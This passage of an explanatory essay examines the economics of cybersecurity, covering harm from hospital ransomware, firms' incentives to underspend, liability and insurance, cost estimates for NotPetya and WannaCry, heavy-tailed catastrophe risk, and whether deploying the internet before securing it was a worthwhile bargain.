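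No one seems to have replicated the Medicare result with other data. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies published up to July 2026, 40 of them qualitative, and did not pool the results because the studies measured such different outcomes. One study they cite found that after an attack on a nearby hospital, survival of cardiac arrest with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%, so the number of patients may have been very small.

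Evidence from Britain is also mixed. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in emergency department deaths during WannaCry, but they call this a crude measure of harm, and it excludes patients who died on the wards. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found higher mortality in 2017 at hospitals that WannaCry had affected, but that may only be because hospitals with outdated computers had other problems too.

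Studies disagree about neighbouring hospitals as well. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths there, although these hospitals took in most of the displaced patients. Osborne found worse outcomes at nearby hospitals but not at the breached ones. However, he measured readmissions and included breaches that never interrupted care.

Severe attacks on hospitals probably kill some patients, though the number is very uncertain. Counting these deaths would add little to a national total of losses. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million or more when they assess regulations. At $10 million each, 76 deaths over six years come to about $127 million a year, while the FBI recorded more than $20 billion in losses for 2025.

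McGlave and colleagues estimate that a cyberattack costs the average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of its annual total, not counting legal and repair bills. Most of the patients went elsewhere, so neighbouring hospitals received much of that revenue.

### Why a firm can rationally spend too little

A company that decides how much to spend on security compares the price of protection with its own expected losses. If it spends s, suffers a breach with probability p(s), and loses L when that happens, its expected cost is:

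Cost to the firm = s + p(s) × L

If the breach also costs other people E, the expected cost to society is:

Cost to society = s + p(s) × (L + E)

Suppose a breach would cost a retailer $1 million and its customers and their banks another $4 million. For $150,000 a year, the retailer could install monitoring that reduces the annual chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. This would prevent an average of $250,000 in losses a year, but only $50,000 of that would be the retailer's, so the retailer declines. Society is then $100,000 a year worse off on average. The monitoring would be worth buying for the retailer only if it had to bear at least half of the losses to customers and banks.

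Romanosky told Insurance Journal that companies act to minimise their own costs and that nobody can begrudge them that. He also said that businesses reportedly lose about 5% of revenue to fraud, which makes a cyber incident costing 0.4% look minor. The gap is even larger because businesses in general lose the 5% every year, while only firms that have had an incident lose the 0.4%.

Schneier concluded from Romanosky's figures that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. This is probably right for many firms, but a low typical cost is weak evidence for it. A firm with a 10% annual chance of a breach would expect to lose $17,000 a year if every breach cost the median of $170,000, but about $600,000 a year if it used the average of nearly $6 million. The right figure for a small firm lies in between, since large companies account for many of the biggest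 losses. A firm that plans only for the typical breach could therefore spend too little on security, even if it counts only its own losses.

The argument that firms spend less on security than would be best for society holds whatever the typical breach costs, as long as a substantial part of the harm falls on others. That clearly happens when a hospital or a claims processor stops working. Bankruptcy adds to the problem, because a firm worth $20 million has little reason to worry about the difference between a $20 million loss and a $200 million one. Ransomware gives firms a stronger incentive to invest in security than the theft of customer data does, because a firm whose factory can't operate loses its own money.

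### What liability, disclosure and insurance can fix

Liability would solve the problem if victims could make the firm pay for all the harm it caused. Customers seldom can, because they must prove that this breach, and not another, caused their loss. Target settled its customers' class action for $10 million, about 14 cents for each of the 70 million people affected. It agreed to pay roughly ten times as much to banks and other card issuers, which could document what they had spent on replacement cards and refunds and had a claim under card network rules. Liability seems to work better when the injured parties are few and well organised. Patients may also have some success, since Straw and colleagues mention a settlement in the first lawsuit to link a cyberattack to an infant's death.

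Disclosure laws require organisations to tell people when their data has leaked, so that customers can protect themselves and investors can react. The direct benefit to customers seems small. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American state laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. Disclosure may do more by embarrassing management. Kamiya and colleagues found that after an attack, companies cut chief executives' bonuses and strengthened risk management. But share prices hardly react unless consumers' financial data is involved, so disclosure does little to protect a company's suppliers or neighbours. And if bond investors penalise every kind of breach equally, as Osborne found, hospitals have no extra financial reason to prevent the worst ones.

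Insurance can improve security if insurers charge careless firms more. In 2016 Romanosky, as quoted by OODA Loop, found no evidence that firms were improving their security in response to their insurance policies. Insurers have since become stricter, and many now refuse to cover a firm that lets staff log in remotely with only a password. But an insurer pays only for losses that the firm would otherwise have to bear. If a hospital owes nothing to the patients of the hospital next door, its premium won't reflect the harm it might do to them. Insurance can even weaken a firm's incentive to be careful by covering part of its losses. It covered about $90 million of Target's $292 million in breach expenses.

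Where these remedies fail, governments can require protection. McGlave and colleagues recommend minimum security standards for hospitals and plans to keep working during an attack. Such rules can also harm patients. *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* in Security Magazine describes an earlier study that found higher death rates among heart attack patients for years after a data breach and attributed them to the security changes hospitals made afterwards. An extra login step, for example, can delay urgent treatment.

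Making an organisation pay for the harm from an attack doesn't always lead it to take precautions. The NHS bore the cost of its own disruption from WannaCry, yet none of the affected organisations had followed official advice to install a Microsoft update that would have fixed the flaw the attack exploited. The update was free, but applying it to old hospital systems took staff time and risked breaking equipment that doctors needed that day.

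## How large are the worst losses?

Six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which exploited the same flaw in Microsoft's software. Many firms still had not installed the update that fixed it. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was destruction, and its makers had no way to restore the files of victims who paid. They targeted Ukraine by spreading it through accounting software that firms there used to file their taxes, and it reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The usual figure for its cost is $10 billion.

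### The cost of NotPetya

That figure comes from Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time, whom *Wired* quoted in 2018. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, found no public calculation behind it. They also worked on the GovAI estimate of cybercrime's total cost.

The best direct evidence is what victims told their shareholders. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) uses company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles to compile the losses of eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. The other five lost a combined $447 million, bringing the total to $1.8 billion.

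Some of this money was delayed rather than lost. The $43 million for the skincare company Beiersdorf seems to consist largely of €35 million in sales that moved from one quarter to the next. But the list omits hospitals, government agencies and private companies, as well as two large victims, Saint-Gobain and DLA Piper, whose trading links were missing from the researchers' data.

Crosignani and his colleagues then estimated what the attack cost the eight firms' customers. They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one of which ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine. Only Maersk had an office in Ukraine, so the second manufacturer shows how the first would have fared without the attack:

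Effect = change in profits at customers of the eight firms − change at similar firms

The researchers measured profits as a percentage of assets and compared firms of similar size in the same industry and country. Profits at the 233 affected customers fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other firms, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. From this, the researchers estimated a loss of $7.3 billion, which they call conservative. That is four times what the eight firms themselves lost.

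The dollar figure is much less certain than the finding that customers suffered. A loss of $7.3 billion across 233 customers is about $31 million each, which is what a fall of 1.3 points would cost a firm with $2.4 billion in assets. But the customers in the sample had average assets of roughly $42 billion. Applying the same fall to all of them would give about $128 billion, or around a fifth of their combined profits, which is hard to believe. A cautious estimate was therefore sensible, but the total depends heavily on the firm size used. MLex's *Biggest cyberattack ever caused 15 billion loss to customers* gives a figure twice as high, apparently from an earlier version of the same research.

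Adding the two parts gives $9.1 billion, close to Bossert's number. Halstead and Righetti point out that this is too high insofar as rival firms picked up the lost business, and too low because it excludes Ukraine, which had about three-quarters of the infections. Including Ukraine brings their total to about $17 billion. They also made an estimate from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya had cost his country 0.5% of GDP. That is about $1,100 per infected computer, and raising the amount for richer countries gives a world total of only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

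Other published figures are no firmer. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, has collected estimates for large cyber events. His *Rewriting History* (2026) reports a RAND range of $3–57 billion for NotPetya, and an $8 billion estimate that began as his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. The true cost was probably between $3 billion and $17 billion, so $10 billion is a reasonable guess but not a measurement.

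### WannaCry and more recent attacks

Nobody seems to have studied WannaCry's effect on company accounts in this way. Published figures of $4 billion and $8 billion both go back to the analytics firm Cyence, whose calculation Halstead and Righetti could not find. They estimate $1–4 billion themselves. The upper figure assumes a loss of $17,000 for each of 230,000 infected computers, the same as their estimate for NotPetya, although WannaCry did less damage to each machine.

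The bottom of the range comes from scaling up the £5.9 million that Ghafur and colleagues estimated for English hospitals, using assumptions in which Halstead and Righetti have little confidence. If the world had lost the same share of its income as the NHS lost of its budget, the total would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion, depending on the NHS estimate used. But the NHS was among the best-known victims because WannaCry hit it so hard, so its losses are a poor guide to the world's.

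Several recent attacks were expensive because they stopped one company on which many others depended. Johansmeyer uses a figure of $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which left hospitals unable to bill insurers. That was the high end of a forecast that UnitedHealth, Change Healthcare's parent company, made two months after the attack. UnitedHealth later put its costs from the attack that year at about $3.1 billion. Neither figure includes the hospitals' losses. In the same year, an attack on CDK, whose software runs car dealerships, cost dealers about $1 billion.

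In 2025 an attack halted production at Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such events, estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers.

### A catalogue of catastrophes

Johansmeyer lists 24 events since 1998 that each caused at least $800 million in losses, in 2025 dollars, and had many direct victims. He leaves out the attack on Jaguar Land Rover because it hit only one company. The choice is debatable, since most of the estimated cost of NotPetya also fell on firms that the worm did not infect.

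The 24 losses total $356 billion, 82% of it from 1998 to 2004. The two largest came from email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, which each cost about $73 billion, adjusted for inflation. This is why Johansmeyer, in *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, denies that NotPetya was the costliest attack in history.

The early figures are very unreliable. Many come from popular lists of the worst viruses, and the largest originated with mi2g, a security consultancy that never published its method. Estimates for SoBig at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The creator of the Melissa worm admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million in damage, but Johansmeyer treated $80 million as an outlier and used $1.3 billion instead.

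Halstead and Righetti compared mi2g's figures with a regular survey of American organisations. Between 1999 and 2003, the losses mi2g estimated rose 46-fold, while those reported in the survey rose 1.6-fold. At the survey's rate of growth, large attacks would have cost about $4 billion in 2003, rather than mi2g's $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the early estimates could be too high by a factor of ten or more.

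This kind of exaggeration only strengthens Johansmeyer's main argument that cyber catastrophes cost much less than natural ones. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) compares $310 billion from an earlier version of his list with $4.3 trillion for natural disasters between 1998 and 2021. For 2024 alone, he puts losses from natural disasters at $320 billion in *Rewriting History* and $635.8 billion in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a set of slides. Either figure is about as large as the total for his cyber list, or larger.

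The comparison holds for catastrophes but not for cybercrime as a whole. Natural disasters cost about $180 billion a year over the period he chose, while the GovAI estimate for cybercrime is about $500 billion a year. The two totals count different things, but one year of ordinary fraud, hacking and defence spending probably costs more than all 24 catastrophes together. So far, the internet has mostly produced losses that are limited in any one event and spread over many victims.

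### Is there such a thing as an average catastrophe?

The events on Johansmeyer's list cost an average of $14.8 billion. That average helps predict future losses only if it stabilizes as more events occur. Under the Pareto distribution described earlier for survey losses, it stabilizes only when the exponent is above 1. At 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, and the observed average tends to keep rising as larger events occur.

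Statisticians disagree about whether the size of data breaches has a finite mean. Maillart and Sornette estimated in 2010 that the number of personal records stolen per breach follows a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest found in 2016 that breach sizes fit a lognormal distribution, which is also very unequal but has a finite mean.

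Both studies measured a breach's size by its number of records, and cost rises more slowly than that number. If cost grows with the square root of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 1.4 for money, and the mean cost is finite. If cost grows almost in proportion to records, the mean cost is still infinite.

Johansmeyer's list allows a rough estimate in dollars. For losses x in billions, all above the $0.8 billion threshold, the standard formula is:

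Exponent = number of events ÷ Σ ln(x ÷ 0.8)

All 24 events give an exponent of about 0.5, but that result depends on the dubious early figures. The six attacks since 2009 give 1.0, with a standard error of 0.4. That estimate is on the boundary, and six events are far too few to tell which side the true exponent is on.

No loss can be infinite, so the average depends on the largest possible loss. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 and the smallest catastrophe costs $1 billion. If no event can cost more than $100 billion, the average is $10 billion. If losses can reach $10 trillion, the average is $100 billion. Most events would be about the same size in both cases, so a short record is little help in determining which average is right.

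### What limits the damage

Johansmeyer thinks the limit is fairly low because people can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week in 2021 because crews had to replace over 22,000 destroyed poles.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. Estimates of the cost run from $1 billion to $5.4 billion, or about $120–640 per computer. NotPetya cost around $15,000 per computer if one accepts the $10 billion total. The CrowdStrike outage affected more than ten times as many computers but probably cost less in total, because the update left data intact and the company quickly published a fix, while NotPetya's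 victims had to rebuild their systems.

Damage also grows more slowly than the number of infected computers. A company that loses a tenth of its machines may have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less. Customers can also often switch to another supplier. Crosignani and colleagues found no fall in profits among customers with five or more suppliers in the attacked firm's industry.

Attackers have their own reasons to hold back. A Ukrainian criminal group infected millions of computers with the Conficker worm in 2008 but never used it for a major attack, because the group feared prosecution. States also have to consider retaliation.

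None of these limits is guaranteed. Reversing the damage depends on backups, and NotPetya nearly wiped all of Maersk's data, including every copy of a server that controlled access to its network. One copy survived only because a blackout in Ghana happened to take it offline shortly before the attack.

### How much worse WannaCry and NotPetya could have been

Halstead and Righetti argue that WannaCry and NotPetya could easily have done far more damage. A security researcher was able to halt most of WannaCry's damage after about seven hours by using a switch it contained. NotPetya's makers designed it to hurt Ukraine, so its spread elsewhere was largely a side effect. Microsoft had released the relevant update about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya, so many computers were already safe.

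Halstead and Righetti estimated in several ways what a worst-case cyberattack could have cost in 2017. WannaCry's infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If they had continued to double at that rate and costs had grown in proportion, the damage would have reached $6 billion after two more hours and $3.9 trillion after thirteen. If NotPetya had cost the whole world 0.5% of GDP, the share that Ukraine's finance minister claimed it had cost Ukraine, the loss would have been $408 billion. Another estimate assumes that 5% of the world's two billion computers would have needed replacing at $500 each. Halstead and Righetti give the result as $25 billion, but their inputs multiply to $50 billion.

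Their final figure of about $100 billion is a judgement based on these results rather than a single calculation. They discount the estimates in the trillions because a worm runs out of new targets, defenders disconnect their machines, and costs do not rise in proportion to infections. They give considerable weight to a Lloyd's of London insurance scenario in which a similar worm causes $85–193 billion in damage. They also think better security has made such an attack harder since 2017, so they treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit today.

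The figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The argument that the actual losses understate the risk is stronger, because it depends less on arithmetic. WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. If each worm had a one-in-ten chance of costing $100 billion instead, the expected cost of the two attacks was about $30 billion, nearly three times the actual $11 billion. One in ten is only an illustration, and the attackers' restraint may have made the true chance lower.

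### What insurers' scenarios assume

Insurers cannot rely on past losses alone, because one event could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Lloyd's has therefore published several scenarios for events that have never happened.

| Lloyd's scenario | Estimated loss | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 2015 | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | An attack blacks out the northeastern United States |
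| Cloud provider, 2017 | $53 billion on average, range $15–121 billion | An attack hits a company that runs computing services for many others |
| Ransomware worm, 2019 | $85–193 billion | 250,000 to 613,000 companies infected through email |
| Financial system, 2023 | $3.5 trillion over five years | A broad attack disrupts finance worldwide |

The figures for the cloud scenario come from International Business Times' *The $120bn threat*. Each row is an exposure estimate. If the 2023 scenario had a 0.5% chance of starting in any given year, its expected cost would be $17.5 billion a year.

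The estimated loss in the worm scenario depends heavily on assumptions about recovery. In the mildest version, the worm encrypts about 30 million computers, or 1.5% of the world's total, and causes a loss of $85 billion, about $2,800 per computer. Lost productivity and consumption account for $50 billion of this, knock-on losses at other firms for $26 billion, and ransom payments for only $1 billion. If the loss per computer were $17,000, as Halstead and Righetti estimate for NotPetya, the same infection would cost about $510 billion. Lloyd's did not fully explain how it estimated the length of the disruption or the knock-on losses, so outsiders cannot easily tell which figure per computer is more realistic.

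The four scenarios also do not form a consistent scale. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that most such scenarios differ in their methods, assumptions and the costs they include.

Johansmeyer considers the $3.5 trillion scenario not credible because it is more than ten times the cost of all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years. That is a good reason to think it unlikely, but it doesn't rule the scenario out. If losses are as heavy-tailed as some of the estimates above suggest, a new record can easily be many times the old one. A better objection would show why banks could restore their systems before losses grew that large.

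### What a clean record proves

No cyberattack appears to have caused $100 billion in losses in the roughly 30 years since the public began to use the internet. If such a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next, the chance of seeing none in n years is:

Chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.5%, 30 clean years would occur 86% of the time, so we would expect a record like ours even if the danger were real. The chance of 30 clean years falls to 5% when the yearly chance is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the record excludes only yearly chances higher than that. It is good evidence against a catastrophe every decade, but it hardly helps us tell whether one happens every 50 years or every 1,000 years.

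How much this matters depends on the size of the catastrophe. At a yearly chance of 9.5%, a $100 billion event would add $9.5 billion a year to expected losses, which is small compared with the $500 billion a year for ordinary cybercrime. A $10 trillion event would add $950 billion a year, nearly twice the ordinary total. Nobody has shown that an event of that size is possible, but we can't conclude from 30 years without one that its expected cost is small.

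The calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed constant. Hospitals, factories and payment systems depend on networks far more than they did in 1996, while software has become harder to attack, and AI may change the risk again. If only the last ten years resemble the present, ten years without such a loss rule out only a yearly probability above about 26%.

Large attacks are also not independent of one another. WannaCry and NotPetya came within two months of each other because both used tools that an anonymous group had stolen from the National Security Agency and published in April 2017. Clustering makes long quiet periods more common for the same average risk, so 30 clean years are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

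## Was deploying first and securing later a tolerable bargain?

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who has worked in cryptography, gives much more weight to the absence of disasters. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he noted that experts had been calling computer security a crisis for 30 years and that none of the giant disasters they warned of had happened. The world economy had meanwhile done very well, even allowing for the crash of 2008, and many people credited much of that success to the same insecure computers and networks.

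Odlyzko drew a blunter conclusion in his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*, excerpted at length in Fabius Maximus' blog post *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019). Security experts, Odlyzko among them, had long complained that accountants and managers, the "bean counters", put short-term budgets ahead of security. He now thought the bean counters had been right. They had understood the basic issues better than the technologists, he wrote in a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?* (2019), although they seldom explained them well. Their job was to limit risk in a human world where computers played a fairly small part, and that never required absolute security.

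Odlyzko thinks at least one "digital Pearl Harbor", a devastating attack through computer networks, will almost surely happen. In his view, people can only make such attacks rarer or less severe, and should weigh them against every other danger the same money could reduce.

### How the patches held

Odlyzko attributes the lack of disasters to older institutions, which made up for the weaknesses of computers. In the 1980s, while technologists worked on secure digital signatures, businesses readily used faxed signatures, which were easy to forge. But a forged fax could rarely do much harm on its own, because a deal also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers, and the forger would have had to fake those too.

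Odlyzko gives voting machines as another example. Electronic voting systems proved untrustworthy, so election officials began adding a paper record that auditors could check afterwards. People can tamper with paper too, but it takes longer and requires more accomplices. In his slides, *How to live and prosper with insecure cyberinfrastructure*, he calls such measures "speed bumps". Large crimes are also slowed by the need for accomplices, since a gang that steals a lot of money needs people to launder it, and each extra person may make a mistake.

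Business email compromise is a hard case for this explanation. A single forged message can cost a firm hundreds of thousands of dollars if a clerk can send the payment without speaking to anyone. A call to the supplier's usual number, the kind of check Odlyzko recommends, would often expose the forgery. American victims still reported losing about $3 billion to this fraud in 2025, so firms evidently don't always adopt old-fashioned checks on their own where they are needed.

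Odlyzko also argues that there was never a secure alternative to choose. Half a century of experience had convinced him that people cannot build complex systems that are secure, and that they could not live with such systems anyway, because they insist on bending rules. For example, a manager about to board a plane will give her password to an assistant if the work has to be done that afternoon. He points out in his slides that society also prospers despite flawed spreadsheets and people who confuse millions with billions.

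This is a good argument against waiting for perfect security, which might never have come, but a weaker one against asking for better security, which many of his critics want. One reader of Schneier's blog asked only that manufacturers avoid gross incompetence when buyers cannot judge a product for themselves, and compared this to fire codes.

### Does prosperity prove that insecurity was cheap?

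An economy can lose a lot of money to insecurity and still grow. If insecurity costs 0.5% of output every year, the economy is always 0.5% smaller than it could be, but it grows at the same rate. Even if the loss had risen from nothing to 5% of output over 30 years, it would have reduced annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. Few people would notice this among recessions and changes in oil prices. Prosperity is therefore evidence against ruinous losses, but it hardly helps distinguish small losses from fairly large ones.

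Odlyzko's comparisons with other dangers have a similar limitation. He asks whether any cyber disaster has hurt a large population nearly as much as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017, and none obviously has. But whether to spend another million dollars on security depends on how much loss it would prevent, not on how much damage hurricanes do.

The same reader who mentioned fire codes complained that Odlyzko had neglected externalities. The complaint is fair, because a firm's survival shows only that its own losses were bearable.

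Other readers thought society had merely been lucky. One called the essay an example of the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a dangerous practice because they have got away with it so far. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the security researcher Dan Geer argues that complexity hides how systems depend on each other, so failures that seem independent can happen together, which makes extreme losses more likely. For instance, two hospitals might use different billing companies to spread their risk without knowing that both companies rent computers from the same provider.

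In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, Odlyzko argued that only well-resourced attackers with plenty of time, chiefly states, could launch a massive attack, and that governments can deter states. If he is right, the absence of catastrophe was not entirely due to luck. He also said that criminals almost always try to steal data or money without destroying systems, but the growth of ransomware has made that claim less convincing.

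Thirty years without a catastrophe could have happened whether the risk was large or almost nonexistent, so the critics' argument about luck weakens Odlyzko's evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong.

### What the past leaves to the future

Schneier largely accepts Odlyzko's account of the past. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), he called Odlyzko's essay worth reading and repeated a concern from his post two months earlier, *Why Internet Security Is So Bad* (2019). He agreed that poor security had not affected people enough to become an issue, but worried that this would change as computers gained control of physical things. An attacker could then kill a driver by taking over the car's brakes, rather than just steal money or secrets from a database. Adam Shostack, in a post of his own, agreed with more of Odlyzko's essay than he disagreed with.

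Someone who shares Schneier's concern can still think that deploying first was right in the 1990s, but early decisions are hard to undo once billions of machines rely on them. Odlyzko himself mentions decades-old flaws built so deeply into modern processors that people will have to live with them for years. Some of the costs of deploying first are therefore still to come, and an estimate that counts only costs to date leaves them out.

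The computer scientist Moshe Vardi is more pessimistic. In a 2017 column for Communications of the ACM, he argued that security never gets a high enough priority because customers pay for features. Vendors fix flaws once someone finds them, and Windows 10 was much more secure than Windows XP, but he doubted that the industry was removing old flaws faster than it was adding new ones. He based this on the number of publicised breaches, which is weak evidence because that number can rise simply because there are more computers or more laws requiring companies to disclose breaches.

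Vardi uses a better measure for cars, deaths per mile, which have fallen even though Americans drive far more than they did a century ago. An equivalent for the internet would be losses per dollar of online trade. Payment fraud, one of the few crimes with figures of this kind, took a slightly smaller share of payments in the Cambridge-led group's 2019 study than in 2012. This does not support the view that security was steadily getting worse, at least for payments.

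Critics can also point to harms that seldom appear in accounts, such as the loss of privacy. Odlyzko replies that companies deliberately build products to collect data about their users, so better security would hardly slow the erosion of privacy. He is right about advertising networks, which track people across the web without hacking. But his reply doesn't cover the Finnish psychotherapy patients whom a hacker blackmailed with their records. They had agreed to let a clinic keep notes, and the harm came from the theft.

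### Compared with what?

To judge the bargain, we need to know how the internet would have turned out if its builders had put security first. Total losses are the wrong figure, because security would have prevented only some of them and would have had costs of its own:

Net cost of deploying first = losses that earlier security would have avoided − (benefits lost to delay + extra expense + benefits lost with openness)

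If the result is negative, deploying first was the better choice.

Much online crime, such as investment scams and payment requests from lookalike addresses, would still happen on a secure network. Odlyzko thinks the main weaknesses are in people, who respond only slightly to education and cannot be re-engineered.

Researchers at CERIAS, Purdue's security centre, reached a similar conclusion about the network. When a newspaper asked whether the world needed a new internet, a post in the centre's *Posts in Policies & Law* answered "Almost certainly, no." It put less blame on the network than on the computers at either end of a connection and on policies, economics and law. An earlier focus on security would have had to cover all of these, so it is harder to estimate how long the work would have taken.

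A hypothetical example shows how avoidable losses could be estimated. Suppose better early security would have prevented three-quarters of business losses and a quarter of individual losses, but left defence spending unchanged. Using the unrounded parts of the GovAI total, that would save about $184 billion of $483 billion, or 38%. Both fractions are guesses, and the saving would be smaller if scams make up more of the losses, or larger if safer software would also have reduced the need for antivirus programs and repairs.

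The value of openness is even harder to estimate. On the early internet, anyone with a connection could start a website or invent a new service without asking permission. Requiring identity checks for every user and approval for every program would have kept out some criminals, but also some of the people who built useful things. A tally of losses and benefits can't include the services those people would never have invented.

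### What is the internet worth?

The cost of delay depends on what people would have missed while they waited. GDP is a poor guide, because it values services at their market price, and most search engines, maps and email accounts are free. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a fixed period (*Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, 2019). Some choices were hypothetical, while in others people received the money only if they went without the service.

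The median user wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps, according to MIT Sloan's *Calculating economic well-being in the Information Age* (2019). Together that is $29,592, more than many people earn in a year. The total can be this high because users were asked how much they would accept to give up each service, not how much they would pay to keep it, which would be limited by what they could afford.

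The question also concerns a different loss from the one a delay would have caused. A person who gives up email while everyone else keeps it misses invitations and perhaps loses work. If nobody had email yet, people would still be using letters, phones and faxes, and would miss email less. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are coarse and that an online experiment excludes people who are offline, around 11% of Americans at the time.

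A later study, *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, estimated the total value of ten popular services in 13 countries. They offered 39,717 Facebook users between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and told them that some would be chosen to do it for real. Of those offered $5, 81% refused, as did 24% of those offered $100. They estimated that the median user valued Facebook at $31 a month. Multiplying each country's median by its number of Facebook users and by 12 gave a value for Facebook of $246 billion a year across the 13 countries.

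To value the other nine services, the researchers showed people short lists and asked what they would miss most and least. The lists also included sums of money and meeting friends in person, and people ranked meeting friends below Google Search. If people in a country cared twice as much about losing a service as about losing Facebook, the researchers gave that service twice Facebook's value. The ten services came to $2.52 trillion, or 5.95% of the countries' combined GDP.

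This method produces much lower values than the 2019 study. The American share, $1.29 trillion, is about $5,000 per adult for all ten services, less than a third of the 2019 figure for search engines alone. Part of the gap arises because someone who gives up Google can switch to another search engine, while someone who gives up all search engines cannot. Still, we should not treat either study as a precise measurement.

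The 5.95% could be too high or too low. Everyone in the sample used Facebook, and the paper had not been peer-reviewed. Four of its eight authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. On the other hand, multiplying the median by the number of users probably gives too low a total, for the same reason that a median understates total losses from crime. Even if nobody who refused $100 valued Facebook at more than $100, the average would be at least about $34. The study also leaves out businesses' gains from the internet and every service outside the ten.

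*GDP-B* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, estimated that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. Over ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make the measured economy about 1% larger from Facebook alone.

### A break-even example

Suppose, for illustration, that the internet brings benefits of 3% of output a year after subtracting losses from insecurity. This is about half of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for ten services. Suppose also that insecurity costs 0.5% of output, close to the GovAI estimate, and that earlier security would have avoided half of that loss.

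Each year of delay then costs 3% of a year's output. Once the more secure internet is running, it saves 0.25% a year, or 7.5% over 30 years of use. The longest delay worth accepting is:

Break-even delay = (0.25% × 30) ÷ 3% = 2.5 years

Securing the internet first would have been the better choice only if it had taken less than 2.5 years. This assumes that security costs nothing extra and leaves the internet just as useful. The second assumption matters a great deal because the 0.25% lost to insecurity is a twelfth of the 3% the internet contributes. On these figures, security that permanently made the internet more than a twelfth less useful would not be worth having, even with no delay.

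The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 years |
| Net benefits of 6% of output | 1.25 years |
| A quarter of losses avoidable | 1.25 years |
| Future money discounted at 3% a year | 1.6 years |
| Benefits grow from zero, and a late internet stays behind | 1.2 years |
| Benefits grow from zero, and a late internet catches up at once | 8.7 years |
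| Rare catastrophes add an expected 0.8% of output a year | 6.5 years |
| Losses of 10% of output | 50 years |

In the two rows where benefits grow, they rise by 0.2% of output each year, reaching 6% after 30 years. If a delayed internet follows the same path from a later start, it is always behind, and the gap is costly once benefits are large. If it catches up at once, society misses only the early years, when benefits were small. Catching up quickly is partly plausible, because computers would have kept getting cheaper during the delay. But people also had to learn what the internet was good for, and they learned much of that by using it.

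The row for rare catastrophes reflects the critics' argument about luck by adding the hypothetical $10 trillion loss discussed earlier. It uses a 9.5% chance each year, the highest the clean record allows. An advocate of security first can therefore make a respectable case using low estimates of ordinary crime, if he also has good reasons to expect very large losses.

The last row corresponds roughly to Cybersecurity Ventures' prediction of $10.5 trillion. It assumes losses of 10% of output and keeps net benefits at 3%, so gross benefits would have to be 13%. If gross benefits stay at the original 3.5%, the internet makes society poorer by 6.5% of output every year. Avoiding half the losses would still leave society 1.5% poorer, so the best choice would have been never to deploy the internet.

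Anyone who quotes the $10.5 trillion figure and also thinks the internet has been good for the world therefore has to believe its benefits are enormous. They may be, since the 2019 answers about search and email imply benefits of that size. A lower figure for losses is easier to defend, for the reasons given earlier, and it makes deploying first look better unless securing the internet first would have caused only a short delay.

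Nobody knows how long a secure internet would have taken to build. If Odlyzko is right that people cannot build one, waiting for it would have meant never deploying, so deploying first was better if the internet is worth having. But this considers only a perfectly secure internet as the alternative, and the internet's builders could also have accepted a shorter delay for a smaller improvement in security.

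### Who gained and who paid?

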